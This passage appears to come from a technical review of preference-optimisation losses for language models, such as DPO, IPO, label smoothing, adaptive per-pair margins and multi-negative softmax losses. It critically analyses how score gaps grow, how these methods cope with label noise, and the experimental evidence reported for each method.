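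Kruzhilov describes the opposite extreme, a rescaled DPO loss that becomes the straight line −Δ/2 as β goes to zero. Its slope is the same at every gap, so the loss does not slow the gap's growth. Runs with this linear loss were less stable than runs with any positive β.

### Wrong labels also limit DPO's gap

Suppose a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. Averaged over pairs that the model treats alike, the push on DPO's gap is

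dΔ/dt = (1 − ε) · β · σ(−βΔ) − ε · β · σ(βΔ)

As the gap widens, the first term shrinks and the second grows. They balance where (1 − ε) · e^(−βΔ) = ε, which gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε)

With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the gap stops growing at log(19)/0.1 ≈ 29. As in the earlier calibration example, DPO settles at the gap that matches the preference rate in the data, here 95%. A target margin of γ = 1 raises the stopping point to about 39.

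With IPO, the gap stops growing even when every label is correct, and wrong labels only lower the value at which it settles. Correct labels pull the gap toward 1/(2τ) and wrong ones toward −1/(2τ), so it settles at the weighted average, (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), where ε is the fraction of wrong labels. With τ = 0.1 and 5% wrong labels, that is 4.5 instead of 5.

The table shows the gap that each equation gives at different training times, with β = τ = 0.1 and a start at 0.

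| Training time t | DPO | DPO with γ = 1 | DPO, 5% wrong labels | IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 30.0 | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 79.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |

Xu and colleagues call the change from unlimited to limited growth a phase transition, but in a finite run the change is gradual. If only 0.1% of the labels are wrong, for example, the gap stops growing at 69, which DPO with perfect labels reaches only at t = 100,000.

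Label smoothing creates the same stopping point on purpose. The developer trains as if each label had a probability ε of being wrong:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ)

Label smoothing applied to DPO is called conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell described in a 2023 note. Smoothing limits the gap more reliably than actual labelling errors do. A model that memorises every pair can keep widening each gap in the direction of its label, right or wrong, so the errors no longer limit it. Smoothing gives each pair a finite gap at which the growth stops.

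### Gap trajectories in trained models

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions with β = τ = 0.1. They used the Adam optimiser and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on correct and incorrect solutions to 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. After 2,000 steps, DPO's gap had reached 1,540, while IPO's fluctuated around 5. They then repeated the comparison on six other models.

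| Model | Final gap, DPO | Final gap, IPO (target 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,540 | about 5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |

The two losses differ clearly in every row. The evidence that IPO's gap settles at its exact target is weaker, since three of the seven models ended with gaps of 2.0 or below. In a separate sweep, Xu and colleagues varied τ to set targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, and measured gaps of 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9. The gap follows the target over most of this range but differs from it by a third on average.

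DPO's gaps are far larger than the derived growth law can explain. At Δ = 1,540 and β = 0.1, the gradient weight is e^(−154), or about 10^(−67), and a pair with so little weight can't widen its own gap in any realistic training time. Its gap probably grows because the pairs share parameters, so updates from pairs that still have some weight also widen the gaps of the others. Adam also enlarges small gradients, which makes growth faster than logarithmic. Xu and colleagues concede that Adam changes the rate, and claim only that growth is slower than linear and has no limit. The fitted law explains 85% of the variance in the main trajectory. In runs with more responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line for 4 and 16 responses, but worse for 8.

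#### The noise series

When Xu and colleagues flipped 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels, DPO's final gaps were 1,041, 114, 97 and 64. The formula gives 29, 22 and 14 for the last three, so the observed gaps are about four times the predicted ones. They therefore replace β with an effective value of β/4.4, fitted to the run without flipped labels. The predictions become 130, 97 and 61, close to the observed gaps.

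How much this confirms is debatable. They can't predict the factor in advance, and it fell from 4.4 to 1.9 when they trained on more data. Their account of Adam doesn't explain the factor either, because they treat Adam as a change in the speed of training, which cannot move a stopping point. They attribute the shift to pairs influencing one another, which is plausible but doesn't determine the size of the factor.

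Random variation is also a problem. Across four seeds, DPO's gap after 1,000 steps without flipped labels was 785, 2,219, 152 and 348. The lowest is not far above the gap of 114 with 5% flipped, and only one value is reported per noise level. But the gap also fell elsewhere with 10% of labels flipped, from 465 to 44 on the full MATH set, from 257 to 41 on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and from 160 to 46 on MBPP (short programming tasks). Memorisation can't account for a drop this large, because learning every label, right or wrong, would have lowered the average gap by only about 20%. So wrong labels strongly limit DPO's gap, though the evidence for the exact formula is weak.

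### Does a stopping point improve the model?

Xu and colleagues applied the result by adding label smoothing with ε = 0.05 to SimPO, which they called TPO-S. A second variant, TPO-H, has a fixed target like IPO's but caps the push for pairs far from that target. They trained three models on UltraFeedback with five seeds each and measured accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions. "Before" is the score after supervised fine-tuning alone.

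| Method | Stopping point in the loss? | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPO-S | yes | 66.8 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.4 | 76.5 ± 0.3 |
| TPO-H | yes | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 60.8 ± 0.3 | 76.1 ± 0.9 |
| SimPO | no | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 60.9 ± 0.2 | 73.9 ± 1.4 |
| DPO | no | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 60.6 ± 0.8 | 71.9 ± 0.6 |
| cDPO | yes | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 59.8 ± 0.4 | 70.6 ± 0.5 |
| IPO | yes | 64.2 ± 0.7 | 59.7 ± 0.6 | 70.3 ± 1.4 |
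| Before | – | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

TPO-S has the highest average on all three models. Its advantage over SimPO has p-values of 0.36, 0.047 and 0.013, in column order, so only the result for Ministral would remain significant after correction for three comparisons. Xu and colleagues present TPO-S as competitive rather than a new best method, which seems right.

The lower half of the table fits less well with the idea that a stopping point helps. Adding smoothing to DPO lowered the score on every model, by about 1 point on average, and IPO also scored below DPO each time. Xu and colleagues suggest that DPO's frozen reference model already limits the gap, so smoothing only removes useful signal. But DPO's gap passes 1,000 in their own trajectories, which is hard to reconcile with such a limit.

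TPO-S probably never reached its stopping point either. Like SimPO, it uses average log-probabilities per token. With β = 0.1 the formula again gives a gap of 29, which would make the chosen response's tokens typically trillions of times as probable as the negative's. At a more realistic per-token gap of 1, the smoothing weakens the push by only about a tenth. The other methods used the default settings from their original papers, which for SimPO probably means a β of 2 or more. If so, the comparison between TPO-S and SimPO changed β as well as the smoothing, and β may account for some of the difference.

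A sweep over ε on the DeepSeek model, with a single seed, raises the same doubt.

| ε | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted gap | 46 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 14 |
| Final gap | 1,605 | 1,264 | 832 | 455 | 341 |
| Best preference accuracy | 52% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 51% |

The final gaps fall as ε rises, as predicted, but they are about 21 to 36 times the formula's values. Xu and colleagues give the range as 25 to 35. They attribute the discrepancy to a smaller effective β on a larger dataset, although in their earlier experiments the effective β rose with more data. A mismatch of units seems more likely to me, because a gap of 832 can hardly be a per-token average. The figures are presumably sums over whole responses. For a response of 100 tokens, 832 is about 8 per token, well below 29.

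The only reported result for SimPO without smoothing is that the gap passed 500 and was still growing. Three of the smoothed runs also ended above 500, so the sweep doesn't show that smoothing limited a gap that would otherwise have grown indefinitely. Accuracy hardly changed, although the final gap varied almost fivefold.

The size of the gap may be a poor guide to quality. On AIME, a set of 30 very hard competition problems, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between gap and accuracy, although a strong correlation would have been hard to detect with so few problems and such low scores. They also report that accuracy peaked at gaps of about 10 to 30 and then declined, which resembles the rise and fall of the win rate in SimPO's margin sweep. If that pattern holds more widely, a stopping point would help only when it lies within the useful range and training reaches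 it.

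## Should every pair have the same target margin?

A constant target margin γ requires the same gap between two almost equally good answers as between a useful answer and nonsense. Several methods instead set a separate margin for each pair, but researchers disagree about which pairs should get larger margins.

Some researchers want a larger margin for clear pairs than for doubtful ones. When two responses are about equally good, the label is nearly random, and training the model to score them far apart teaches it noise. Others want to train harder on difficult pairs, or on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order, because those are the errors that training is supposed to correct. The two approaches conflict when the model ranks a doubtful pair against its label. Either the annotator or the model may be wrong, and the model's score gap isn't enough to tell which.

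### Margins from the rating gap

In ODPO, Amini and colleagues' variant of DPO, the margin depends on the logarithm of the rating gap:

L = −log σ(βΔ − γ_i), with γ_i = α · log(rating_w − rating_l)

Here α sets the strength of the margin, and α = 0 gives plain DPO. When the rating gap is below 1, the logarithm is negative, so the loss pushes the two responses apart less than DPO would.

The first ODPO experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier rated negative reviews from 0 to 0.5 and positive ones from 1.5 to 2. A pair with one review of each kind therefore has an offset between 0 and 0.69, and a pair with two reviews of the same kind has an offset below −0.69. At a rating gap of 0.05, the offset is −3.0 and the gradient weight starts at 0.05, compared with 0.5 without an offset. For a clear pair, the weight starts at 0.67 at most. So ODPO's main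 effect here was probably to give near-ties very little weight, more than to require a large margin for clear pairs.

Amini and colleagues ran DPO and ODPO over the same range of β and looked at the runs that no other run beat on both reward and closeness to the reference model. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all of these runs were ODPO runs; with 7,500 pairs, 66% were. On a second task, reducing toxic text from GPT-Neo 2.7B, ODPO almost halved toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were much closer.

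The third task was summarisation with GPT-J 6B, using human ratings on a seven-point scale. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of direct comparisons with DPO at five sampling temperatures. Each figure is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from 50%. None of these comparisons includes DPO with a constant margin, so they don't show whether varying the margin between pairs matters.

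Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), which Kim, Seo and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the same information differently. It turns the rating gap into a probability p that the chosen response would win, and trains toward p instead of toward certainty:

L = −p · log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βΔ)

Giving each pair its own label probability p is label smoothing with a different amount for each pair. Each pair's margin Δ therefore has its own stopping point, where the net pull p − σ(βΔ) is zero.

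### Margins from the model's current gap

Many datasets have no ratings. γ-PO, from Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, takes the model's own score gap as a sign of how trustworthy a pair is. At each step it picks the margins that make the loss smallest, with a penalty of strength κ for departing from a common value γ₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives

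γ_i = C · exp(−(γ₀/κ) · σ(γ_i − βΔ_i))

where C keeps the average margin at γ₀. The σ term is the pair's gradient weight, so pairs with a high weight get a smaller margin and pairs that the model already separates well get a larger one. The largest margin can exceed the smallest by a factor of e^(γ₀/κ) at most.

Sun and colleagues describe this as label smoothing that is stronger for ambiguous pairs, but their formula doesn't support that for all such pairs. If the gap is positive but small, the rule lowers the margin below γ₀, and the equivalent amount of smoothing is negative.

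AMaPO, from Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, works in the opposite direction. Deng and colleagues argue that DPO and SimPO waste updates on pairs that are already in the right order, and that DPO also does too little about the wrong ones. With μ and s for the mean and standard deviation of βΔ in the current batch, and SimPO's length-normalised score, their rule is

z_i = μ · (μ − βΔ_i)/s

γ_i = β · exp(z_i) if z_i > 0, otherwise 0

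A pair above the batch mean gets no margin, while a pair below it gets one that grows exponentially with the shortfall. The margin jumps at the mean because exp(0) is 1. With β = 3, the value that worked best in tests on a Llama 3 base model, and a batch mean of 0.4, the gradient weight is 0.40 for a pair just above the mean and 0.93 for a pair just below it. Both pairs are already in the right order, so the rule separates below-average pairs from above-average ones, which isn't quite the distinction the argument calls for. If the batch mean is negative, the rule reverses and gives margins to the better-ordered pairs.

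Two related methods come from overlapping groups of researchers. α-DPO (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varies SimPO's margin between pairs with the help of a reference model. β-DPO (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) leaves the margin alone and adapts β once per batch:

β_batch = β · (1 + a · (average Δ in the batch − Δ₀))

where a is between 0 and 1 and Δ₀ is a threshold. The reason for it is an experiment in which the best β depended on the data. When the two responses were close, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33%. When they were far apart, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%. β-DPO also samples each batch so that pairs with extreme gaps appear less often.

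A batch usually mixes clear and doubtful pairs, but they all get the same β. The formula can also produce a negative β if the average gap falls more than 1/a below the threshold, and training then makes the rejected response more probable. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) raises both objections and proposes a rule for individual pairs.

### Weights from a separate reward model

Rho's method, MADPO, first trains an ordinary reward model on the preference data. Let h be the difference between its rewards for the chosen and the rejected response. MADPO then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight w that depends on h:

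c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + A · exp(λ(|h| − h₀))), with A = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)

w = σ(c·h)/σ(h) if h > −h₀, otherwise 1

L = −w · log σ(βΔ)

The coefficient c is above 1 for pairs with |h| below the threshold h₀ and below 1 for the rest, and λ sets how sharp the change is. For a close pair, c moves the optimum from βΔ = h to βΔ = c·h. If the reward model gives the chosen response a 62% chance of winning (h = 0.5) and c = 2.4, the language model trains toward 77%.

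MADPO therefore has the effect of a margin without subtracting one, and Rho presents it as learning more aggressively from subtle preferences. But the weights can also nearly remove pairs whose labels the reward model contradicts. With c_max = 4 and h₀ = 7, which Rho used in some tests, and with c_min = 0 and λ = 1, a pair with h = 2 has a weight of 1.13, while a contradicted pair with h = −2 has a weight of 0.003. Much of the "amplification" may come from discarding such labels, so MADPO also partly serves the first group's aim.

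Rho states a target of c·h for every pair, but its damping of clear pairs is weaker than this suggests, because the cutoff at −h₀ leaves contradicting labels on those pairs at full weight. When the calculation includes this effect, the optimal βΔ is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 below h, however small c is. Rho's ablation is consistent with this. Against the untrained model, amplification alone had a net win rate (wins minus losses) of 80% to 83%, compared with 48% to 52% for damping alone and 42% to 45% for plain DPO.

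### A clear pair and a doubtful pair

Suppose the clear pair has a rating gap of 4 and the model already ranks it correctly, with βΔ = 1. The doubtful pair has a rating gap of 0.5, and the model narrowly ranks it in the wrong order, with βΔ = −0.2. The table uses α = 1 for ODPO and p = σ(rating gap) for MMPO. For γ-PO, γ₀ = κ = 1 and the two pairs form the whole batch. AMaPO has β = 2, a batch mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. MADPO has h equal to the rating gap, c_max = 4, c_min = 0, λ = 1 and h₀ = 2. The weights include MADPO's factor w, and those for MMPO are the net pull.

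| Rule | Margin, clear | Margin, doubtful | Weight, clear | Weight, doubtful | Doubtful ÷ clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No margin | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Constant γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| ODPO | 1.39 | −0.69 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| MMPO | – | – | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| γ-PO | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| AMaPO | 0 | 2.98 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| MADPO | – | – | 0.18 | 0.68 | 3.7 |

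The values in the last column differ about sixfold between ODPO and MADPO, so the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of a constant γ. γ-PO gives nearly the same result as a constant margin. Its stated purpose is to favour clear pairs, but the doubtful pair still has more influence on training than the clear one.

The rules also treat wrong labels differently. If an annotator swaps the responses in the clear pair, βΔ becomes −1. Plain training gives the swapped pair a weight of 0.73, and AMaPO gives it 0.998, close to the maximum. In ODPO, a wrong verdict between two similar responses has a small rating gap and little weight, but a confident rating in the wrong direction gets a large margin.

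### Semantic distance, ratios and uncertainty

Mohri and Zhong's Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO) multiplies the margin by the distance in meaning between the two responses, rather than using ratings or the model's scores. Near-synonyms therefore need almost no separation, while unrelated answers need the full margin. Mohri and Zhong argue that a uniform margin makes a model learn spurious differences between interchangeable responses. In tests on UltraFeedback and on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller preference dataset, SA-DPO did better than DPO and SimPO. Its headline win rate was 58.5% in head-to-head comparisons of generated text.

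However, distance in meaning doesn't always match difference in quality. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem can be identical except for the last digit, with only one of them right, while two good poems can have nothing in common. A margin based on semantic distance would be small for the solutions, where the preference is certain, and large for the poems.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, replace SimPO's β and γ with one number, ξ. With a_w and a_l for the average log-probability per token of the two responses, their loss is

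L = LeakyReLU(ξ − (a_w − a_l)/|a_w + a_l|)²

The LeakyReLU function leaves positive inputs unchanged and shrinks negative ones to near zero, so the loss has almost no effect once the ratio passes ξ. The denominator is held constant when computing the gradient. Although ξ is the same for every pair, the required gap is ξ · |a_w + a_l|, which is larger for less probable responses. With ξ = 0.35, two responses with average log-probabilities of about −0.5 per token need a gap of 0.35, while two with averages of about −1.5 need a gap of 1.05.

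Fan and colleagues set ξ to a percentile of the model's ratios before training, using the 95th for data labelled by a strong reward model and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one. When they removed the LeakyReLU that makes the loss one-sided, the loss also pulled back pairs that had passed ξ, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, slightly below the model's score before preference training.

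They also tested how sensitive SimPO is to γ, using Pythia 2.8B. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on pairs with small gaps, but changed it only from 31% to 30% on pairs with large gaps. They conclude that the right γ depends on the gaps in the data. But they used β = 2 for the first group and β = 10 for the second, so γ = 6 set a target gap in log-probability per token of 3 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. At a gap of 3, the chosen response's tokens are typically about 20 times as probable as the negative's, and a target that large would probably ruin training on any data.

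The most elaborate proposal comes from Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. It combines a margin γ·k, where k is the annotators' grade for the strength of the preference, with a scale q for each prompt. Their better version puts

(βΔ − γk)/q

inside the sigmoid. The scale doesn't move the point at which the pair reaches its margin, but a large q makes the loss less sensitive to shortfalls. For γk = 2 and a current gap of zero, q = 2 lowers the pull on βΔ from 0.88 to 0.37. In the other version, βΔ/q − γk, a larger q raises the gap that the pair has to reach.

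Few prompts have enough comparisons to estimate q directly. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train five pilot models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure how far each pilot falls short of the margins on the remaining prompts. They then train a small network to predict q, between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. They caution that q may reflect errors in the pilots as much as disagreement among annotators. Part of q can also be an artefact of response length, so their best model divides each score by the number of tokens.

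### How large are the gains?

γ-PO, AMaPO and ξ-DPO all build on SimPO and on prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives their gains over SimPO in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ-PO | +1.1 | +1.9 | Gemma 2 9B +1.1, Qwen2.5 7B +5.7 |
| AMaPO | +1.4 | +2.4 | Llama-3-8B-Base +4.4, Mistral-7B-Base +2.8 |
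| ξ-DPO | +3.3 | +3.0 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with stronger labels +1.9, Gemma 2 9B +3.0 |

Sun and colleagues give standard errors of 1.4 to 1.5 points for raw win rates on most of these models, so several of the gains are about as large as the noise. γ-PO's gains were larger on Arena-Hard, at 2.2 to 6.7 points. On Qwen, ordinary label smoothing gives much of γ-PO's advantage without an adaptive margin. SimPO with label smoothing reached 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 39.0% for γ-PO and 33.3% for plain SimPO. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, α-DPO beat SimPO by 1.0 to 3.1 points, and ξ-DPO beat α-DPO on three of four models.

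AMaPO also improved ranking accuracy over SimPO by 0.6 to 1.7 points on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between responses. In its ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, three of four simplified versions had a higher win rate than the full method's 46.1%. The best of them, at 48.6%, no longer set the margin to zero for well-ordered pairs, a step meant to prevent wasted updates. But that version scored lower on MT-Bench, and the base model did 4 points worse with the same change. The paper's evidence for setting the margin to zero on well-ordered pairs is therefore mixed.

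MADPO's gains are much larger, but they come from one model and one task. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries and had Gemini 3 Flash judge responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. The net win rate was 31% to 35% against DPO and 2% to 11% against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Rho didn't compare MADPO with SimPO, with a constant margin, or with DPO on data filtered with the reward model to remove suspicious labels. The last comparison would be the most informative, given how the weights treat contradicted labels.

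#### Were the baselines tuned as well?

Baseline margins were often not tuned, or not over the same range. Sun and colleagues searched γ values from 0.3 to 1.0 for SimPO, but selected 0.15 for γ-PO on Mistral. These values seem to be in units of the score, since the margins they plot for Llama are near 4, the product of the listed γ = 0.4 and β = 10. Meng and colleagues' best setting for Mistral-Instruct was 0.12 in those units, so the search for the SimPO baseline probably left out the best region. The plotted margins for Mistral also vary only from about 0.23 to 0.28. A difference of 0.05 changes a gradient weight by at most 0.0125, which can hardly explain a gain of 1.9 points, whereas a better common margin could.

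Deng and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly. But their DPO and SimPO win rates on both Mistral models are identical to those published by Meng and colleagues, so they may have reused those figures instead of rerunning the baselines. If so, small differences in set-up could account for part of the gain.

Khorasani and colleagues compared several methods on the same data, which is rare for this question. They trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3, a dataset with human grades for preference strength, and used a reward model to compare each method's outputs with DPO's on 800 prompts. A score of 50% means no difference from DPO, and for most methods the 95% interval extends about 3 to 3.5 points either side of the score.

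| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin γ·k, no prompt scale | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| γ-PO added to DPO | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| β-DPO | 24.5% | 8.7% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margin γ·k with prompt scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| The same, with length-normalised scores | 61.5% | 65.3% |

None of the earlier adaptive-margin methods clearly beat DPO on both models. On the 8B model, SimPO, which uses a constant margin, did better than all of them, although it also scores responses differently. Tuning is a problem in this test too, because Khorasani and colleagues took the baseline settings from the literature or earlier development and did not retune them exhaustively. β-DPO's collapse, with responses more than twice as long as DPO's on the 8B model, seems to result from a bad setting, because the same method came close to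 MADPO in Rho's tests.

In the paper's own method, fixing the learned scale q at 1 and changing nothing else lowered the 8B model's score from 65.3% to 56.6%, so learning the scale seems to matter. Without length normalisation, the learned scale added only 1 point on that model and 5 on the smaller one. All of these runs used a single seed.

#### Do the gains survive wrong labels?

The main argument for smaller margins on doubtful pairs is that they protect against wrong labels, but only Sun and colleagues measured output quality with flipped labels. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on data in which they had flipped labels at random. The figures are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

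| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Total drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 26.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 3.8 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 27.1 | 25.9 | 24.1 | 3.0 |
| SimPO with β-DPO's rule | 27.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 | 3.3 |
| SimPO with γ-PO's rule | 29.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 4.3 |

γ-PO stays ahead at every noise level, but it also loses the most. Its lead over the next best method shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.3. It started from a better score and kept part of the advantage, which is different from being robust to noise. Random flips are also a poor imitation of human error, because people presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, and those are the ones that the rule is meant to discount.

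Rho flipped the labels of 30% of the training pairs, choosing them from those the reward model had scored as clear, but recorded only the size of the gradients. The gradients stayed close to DPO's with the cutoff at −h₀ but rose by orders of magnitude without it. The cutoff treats the flipped pairs exactly as DPO would, so it prevents a crash but does not protect the model from the wrong labels. Deng and colleagues did not test AMaPO with flipped labels, although its rule gives such pairs nearly the maximum weight.

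#### What does the extra information cost?

The rules that use only the model's current gap add little computation. γ-PO lengthened training by 0.5% to 0.7%, and AMaPO needs only two statistics per batch. Using the rating gap also adds little computation if a reward model has already scored the responses to decide which is chosen and which is rejected, as in the UltraFeedback set-ups above. If people label the pairs, someone also has to collect grades for the responses.

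MADPO needs a second model of the same size, trained on the same pairs before the main run. Rho used low-rank adapters for both models, which reduces the computation, but the method still brings back the separate reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. The uncertainty-normalised method needs more computation. Each of its five pilots trains on four fifths of the data, so together they add the equivalent of four full runs if they train for as long per example as the final model. Khorasani and colleagues matched the length of the final run with DPO's but not the total computation, so it is unknown whether DPO or SimPO would perform as well if developers used the same amount of extra computation to tune β and γ.

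## How can one loss compare a chosen response with many negatives?

The losses in the previous sections compare two responses at a time, but developers often have more than two. UltraFeedback, for example, contains four rated responses per prompt. A single loss can use them all by comparing the chosen response with K negatives at once.

Write Δ_i for the score gap between the chosen response and negative i. For the three simplest losses of this kind, the gradient is

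∇L = −β · Σ_i w_i · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_i|x)]

where w_i is the gradient weight of negative i. Each update pushes a negative down in proportion to its own weight, and pushes the chosen response up in proportion to the total. With one negative and w = σ(−βΔ), this is DPO.

### The softmax loss

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. People first pick the best of all the responses, with probabilities proportional to exp(r), then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses,

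p(A, then B, then C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) · e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, used this model to derive S-DPO, a loss for language models that recommend films, books or music. The prompt lists items from a user's history, the chosen response is the title of the item the user picked next, and the negatives are titles drawn at random. These data show which item came first but not the order of the others, so the probability is a sum over every possible order of the negatives. The factors for the later places add up to 1, which leaves

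p(chosen response first) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + Σ_i e^(r_i))

As in DPO, β times the score can replace each reward, because the Z(x) term cancels. The loss and the weights are

L = log(1 + Σ_i exp(−βΔ_i))

w_i = exp(−βΔ_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(−βΔ_j))

The weight w_i is the probability that negative i is the best response when the current model is treated as a Plackett-Luce model. With K negatives and equal scores for all responses, the weights sum to K/(K+1). This is 0.75 for three negatives, compared with 0.5 in DPO, so extra negatives act somewhat like a target margin.

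*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same loss to models that handle images as well as text, and *STAIF* (2026) applies it to complex instructions. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the full ranking, so its loss has another term for each later place. This uses more information, but errors in the lower ranks then affect training too.

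The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds between two responses don't depend on which others are available. This assumption is doubtful when the negatives resemble one another. Suppose annotators are evenly split between A and B, and someone adds two near-copies of B. Most annotators who liked A would presumably still pick it, but the model lowers A's chance from 50% to 25%. Samples from one language model can be this similar, and the softmax loss then counts what is really one negative several times.

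### Averaging over pairs or over scores

The averaged-pair loss applies DPO to each negative separately and takes the mean:

L = −(1/K) · Σ_i log σ(βΔ_i), with w_i = σ(−βΔ_i)/K

In this loss, a negative's weight doesn't depend on the other negatives. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss "All-Pairs" and extends it to several chosen responses by averaging over every combination of a chosen response and a negative. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested two related versions on UltraFeedback. One paired the best response with each of the other three. The other summed the loss over all six pairs, so a middle-ranked response was the negative in some pairs and the chosen response in others.

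One can also average the scores first and apply the logistic loss once:

L = −log σ(β · Δ̄), with w_i = σ(−β · Δ̄)/K

where Δ̄ is the mean of the K gaps. This is DMPO (direct multi-preference optimisation), which Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, also proposed for recommendation. Every negative gets the same weight, which they describe as more diverse and uniform learning. Leng and colleagues call their version "Margin", although it contains no target margin. It averages the scores of the chosen responses as well.

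### Three negatives under three losses

Suppose a chosen response scores above its three negatives by βΔ = 0.5, 2 and 4. The first negative is the hard one, because the model scores it almost as high as the chosen response.

| Loss | Weight at βΔ = 0.5 | Weight at βΔ = 2 | Weight at βΔ = 4 | Total | Hard negative's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.345 | 0.077 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 80% |
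| Averaged pairs | 0.126 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 73% |
| Averaged scores | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.10 | 33% |

The totals differ by a factor of four, but Adam largely cancels any factor common to all prompts, so the shares matter more. Chen, Tan and colleagues say that S-DPO's built-in emphasis on hard negatives is an advantage over DPO and makes training more effective and stable. In this example, though, the averaged-pair loss divides the push in almost the same proportions as S-DPO, because σ(−βΔ) is close to exp(−βΔ) when the chosen response is well ahead.

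The softmax and averaged-pair losses diverge when the model ranks negatives above the chosen response. For three negatives with βΔ = −4, −1 and 2, the softmax loss gives the hardest negative 95% of the total weight. The averaged-pair loss gives it 54%, because averaging over K pairs limits each pair's absolute weight to 1/K. The softmax loss therefore concentrates on the worst error if that negative really is bad, but if it is a good answer with a wrong label, nearly the whole update for that prompt goes in the wrong direction.

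Averaging the scores has a different weakness, because easy negatives can offset a hard one. With βΔ = −1, 5 and 5, the model still scores one negative above the chosen response, but the mean is 3 and the total weight is only 0.05, compared with 0.25 for averaged pairs and 0.73 for the softmax loss. Training on averaged scores can also lower the loss by pushing the two easy negatives down further, without correcting the wrong order.

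#### Do the three losses lead to the same model?

Suppose annotators repeatedly pick the best of three responses, and choose A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Each time, the winner is the chosen response and the other two are negatives. The softmax loss and the averaged-pair loss are both lowest when the model's Plackett-Luce probabilities match these percentages. For the averaged-pair loss, this is because A wins two thirds of the trials that either A or B wins, so the loss for that pair is lowest at a scaled gap of log 2, regardless of C. The two losses can therefore have the same optimum even though they weight the negatives differently during training.

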